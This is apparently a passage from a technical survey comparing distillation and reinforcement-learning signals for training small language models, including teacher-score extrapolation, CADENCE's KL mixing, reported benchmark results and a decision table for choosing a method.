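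*Muted Distillation* (2026), a method for making agents use fewer tokens, also had mixed results from adding the reward and the teacher's signal. On a spreadsheet benchmark, training with the reward alone made the student's episodes 2.4 times as long as they were originally. Adding the teacher's signal removed this growth and improved accuracy. Elsewhere, the two signals seemed to conflict.

Unlike the sum, Distilled RL makes no use of the teacher's scores when all eight answers fail, because $A$ is then zero. It therefore depends on the student's pass rate as much as GRPO does. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the share of problems on which every answer failed fell faster than with GRPO or distillation. They think that methods the student learned from successes on some problems carried over to others. This requires the student to solve some problems to begin with.

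The teacher's style can matter as much as its accuracy. A second 8B teacher, trained with a length penalty, scored 58.9% with answers about 14% shorter. The 4B student it guided scored 56.9%, slightly below GRPO without a teacher.

### Scaling the teacher's score

A different way past the teacher uses no outcome reward during distillation. In *Learning beyond Teacher*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare the teacher with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the student before training, and exaggerate the difference:

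$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_T}{\pi_\theta}+(\lambda-1)\log\frac{\pi_T}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}.$$

All three probabilities are for the sampled token. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives ordinary on-policy distillation. The formula printed in their paper has the opposite sign, which would push the student away from the teacher. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) and *ErrOPD* (2026) give the formula with the sign used above.

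The optimum for whole answers is proportional to $\pi_T^{\lambda}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\lambda}$. If the student started with a 50% chance of writing the right product and its teacher has an 80% chance, the target at $\lambda=1.25$ is 85%. If the same probabilities described starting an answer with "We", that target would also be 85%. Extrapolation relies on the assumption that whatever reinforcement learning changed in the teacher was an improvement and should go further, because it adds no information about which answers are right.

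That assumption is most plausible when the teacher is a copy of the student trained further with reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, then distilled the result into the original model. On four mathematics competitions, the teacher averaged 46.0%, while the student averaged 46.5% with ordinary distillation and 48.0% with $\lambda=1.25$. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher's average only to 46.9%, so undertraining of the teacher doesn't fully explain the student's 48.0%.

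Setting $\lambda$ to 1.5 could destabilize training and lower accuracy, and answers kept getting longer as $\lambda$ rose. The researchers chose 1.25 after comparing values on the same benchmarks they used for evaluation, so the reported result is probably slightly inflated.

If the teacher is a larger model, the difference between it and the untrained student also reflects size and pretraining. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest using the teacher's checkpoint from before reinforcement learning as the reference. This improved results further in their tests, but developers often don't have that checkpoint, and running it adds computation.

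### Mixing the two directions of KL

Sang and colleagues use the forward KL first and the reverse KL afterwards. Jha and Kumar (2026), in *CADENCE*, blend the two on student-written text:

$$A_t=(1-b)\ln\frac{\pi_T}{\pi_\theta}+b\,\frac{N\rho_t}{\sum_{s=1}^{N}\rho_s}.$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, capped at 10, and $b$ falls from 1 to 0 during training. Without a baseline, the forward terms for "is", "54" and "and" are 0.60, 0.02 and 2.39, and the reverse terms are −0.69, −4.16 and 0.69. Training therefore mostly reinforces "and" at first and later mostly penalizes "54", the wrong product.

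How fast $b$ falls depends on coverage. CADENCE takes the teacher's 20 most likely tokens and measures how much of their probability lies on tokens that the student gives more than a 1 in 1,000 chance. Once the running average of this measure passes 15%, $b$ falls faster. The method also starts with a 20-step warm-up on teacher-written answers, and removing it lowered performance by 3.2 points.

Jha and Kumar distilled a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, which scored 82.1% on GSM8K, into a 0.5-billion-parameter student at 48.7%. The scores below are averages over five training runs:

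| Training | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Reverse KL alone | 53.5% |
| Forward KL alone | 55.8% |
| Scheduled mixture | 63.1% |
| Mixture plus a right-or-wrong reward | 65.4% |
| Full CADENCE | 69.8% |

Adding the right-or-wrong reward to an already dense signal improved results by 2.3 points. But that version also sampled four answers per problem and, going by the paper's efficiency figures, used about three times the compute, so some of the gain may come from the extra answers.

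The full method also gives wrong answers partial credit for being numerically close. If the right result is 612, an answer of 600 earns 0.098 and an answer of 84 earns 0.054, compared with at least 0.30 for the right one. Removing this credit lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. The credit is still risky because the loss makes every answer with a positive reward more likely, so a group containing only near misses would train the student to repeat them. A close number also doesn't guarantee sound working. The paper gives conflicting figures for the share of answers that earned any of the original reward, 38% in the abstract and 49% in the text.

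### Students that surpass their teachers

The clearest cases of a student outperforming its teacher involve models of the same size. Besides the mathematics result, Yang and colleagues combined a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist into one student with $\lambda=1.25$. The student averaged 47.7% on mathematics and 62.0% on code, while the specialists scored 46.0% and 61.2% in their own subjects. These margins are small, and sampling noise could account for about a point of the difference in mathematics.

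Most students still scored below their larger teachers. Extrapolation raised a 4B student from 42.6% to 45.3%, while its 30-billion-parameter teacher scored 59.7%. When Wang and colleagues tried extrapolation, their 4B student reached 56.6%, below both its teacher and GRPO. Their best student, trained with Distilled RL, matched the teacher's average almost exactly and beat it on some individual tests. Sang and colleagues' best student scored 79.3% on MATH-500, against 88.4% for its teacher. Jha and Kumar got their best result with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, where the student scored 72.1% on GSM8K against the teacher's 79.4%.

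In theory, a student trained with an outcome reward is no longer limited by its teacher, but no small student clearly outperformed a larger teacher in these experiments. The student's size may have become the limit instead.

### A table for the decision

| Situation | Preferred signal | Main risk | Measurement that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher, and the student sometimes succeeds | Outcome reward | Too few groups with both right and wrong answers | Share of groups that produce an update |
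| No teacher, and the student almost never succeeds | Self-distillation from error messages or reference solutions | Habits that only make sense with the hidden information | Accuracy on new kinds of problems, and a run with an empty reference |
| A larger model exists but isn't good enough at the task | Outcome reward on the larger model, then distillation | The student can't absorb the improvement | Comparison with direct GRPO on the same problems |
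| A good teacher, but the student almost never succeeds | Imitation of teacher text, then teacher scores | A student too small to copy the teacher | KL on the teacher's training answers |
| A good teacher that stays reliable on student text | Teacher scores | Agreement improves while accuracy doesn't | Accuracy on held-out problems at each checkpoint |
| A good teacher that loses its lead on student text | Teacher scores on shortened rollouts, or outcome reward | The teacher endorses the student's errors | Teacher's lead after 25%, 50% and 75% of the answer |
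| The student is close to its teacher | Outcome reward, with little or no weight on the teacher | The teacher holds the student back | A second run with the teacher's weight set to zero |
| The teacher is the student after reinforcement learning | Teacher scores with $\lambda$ slightly above 1 | Exaggerated habits and longer answers | Accuracy and answer length compared with $\lambda=1$ |
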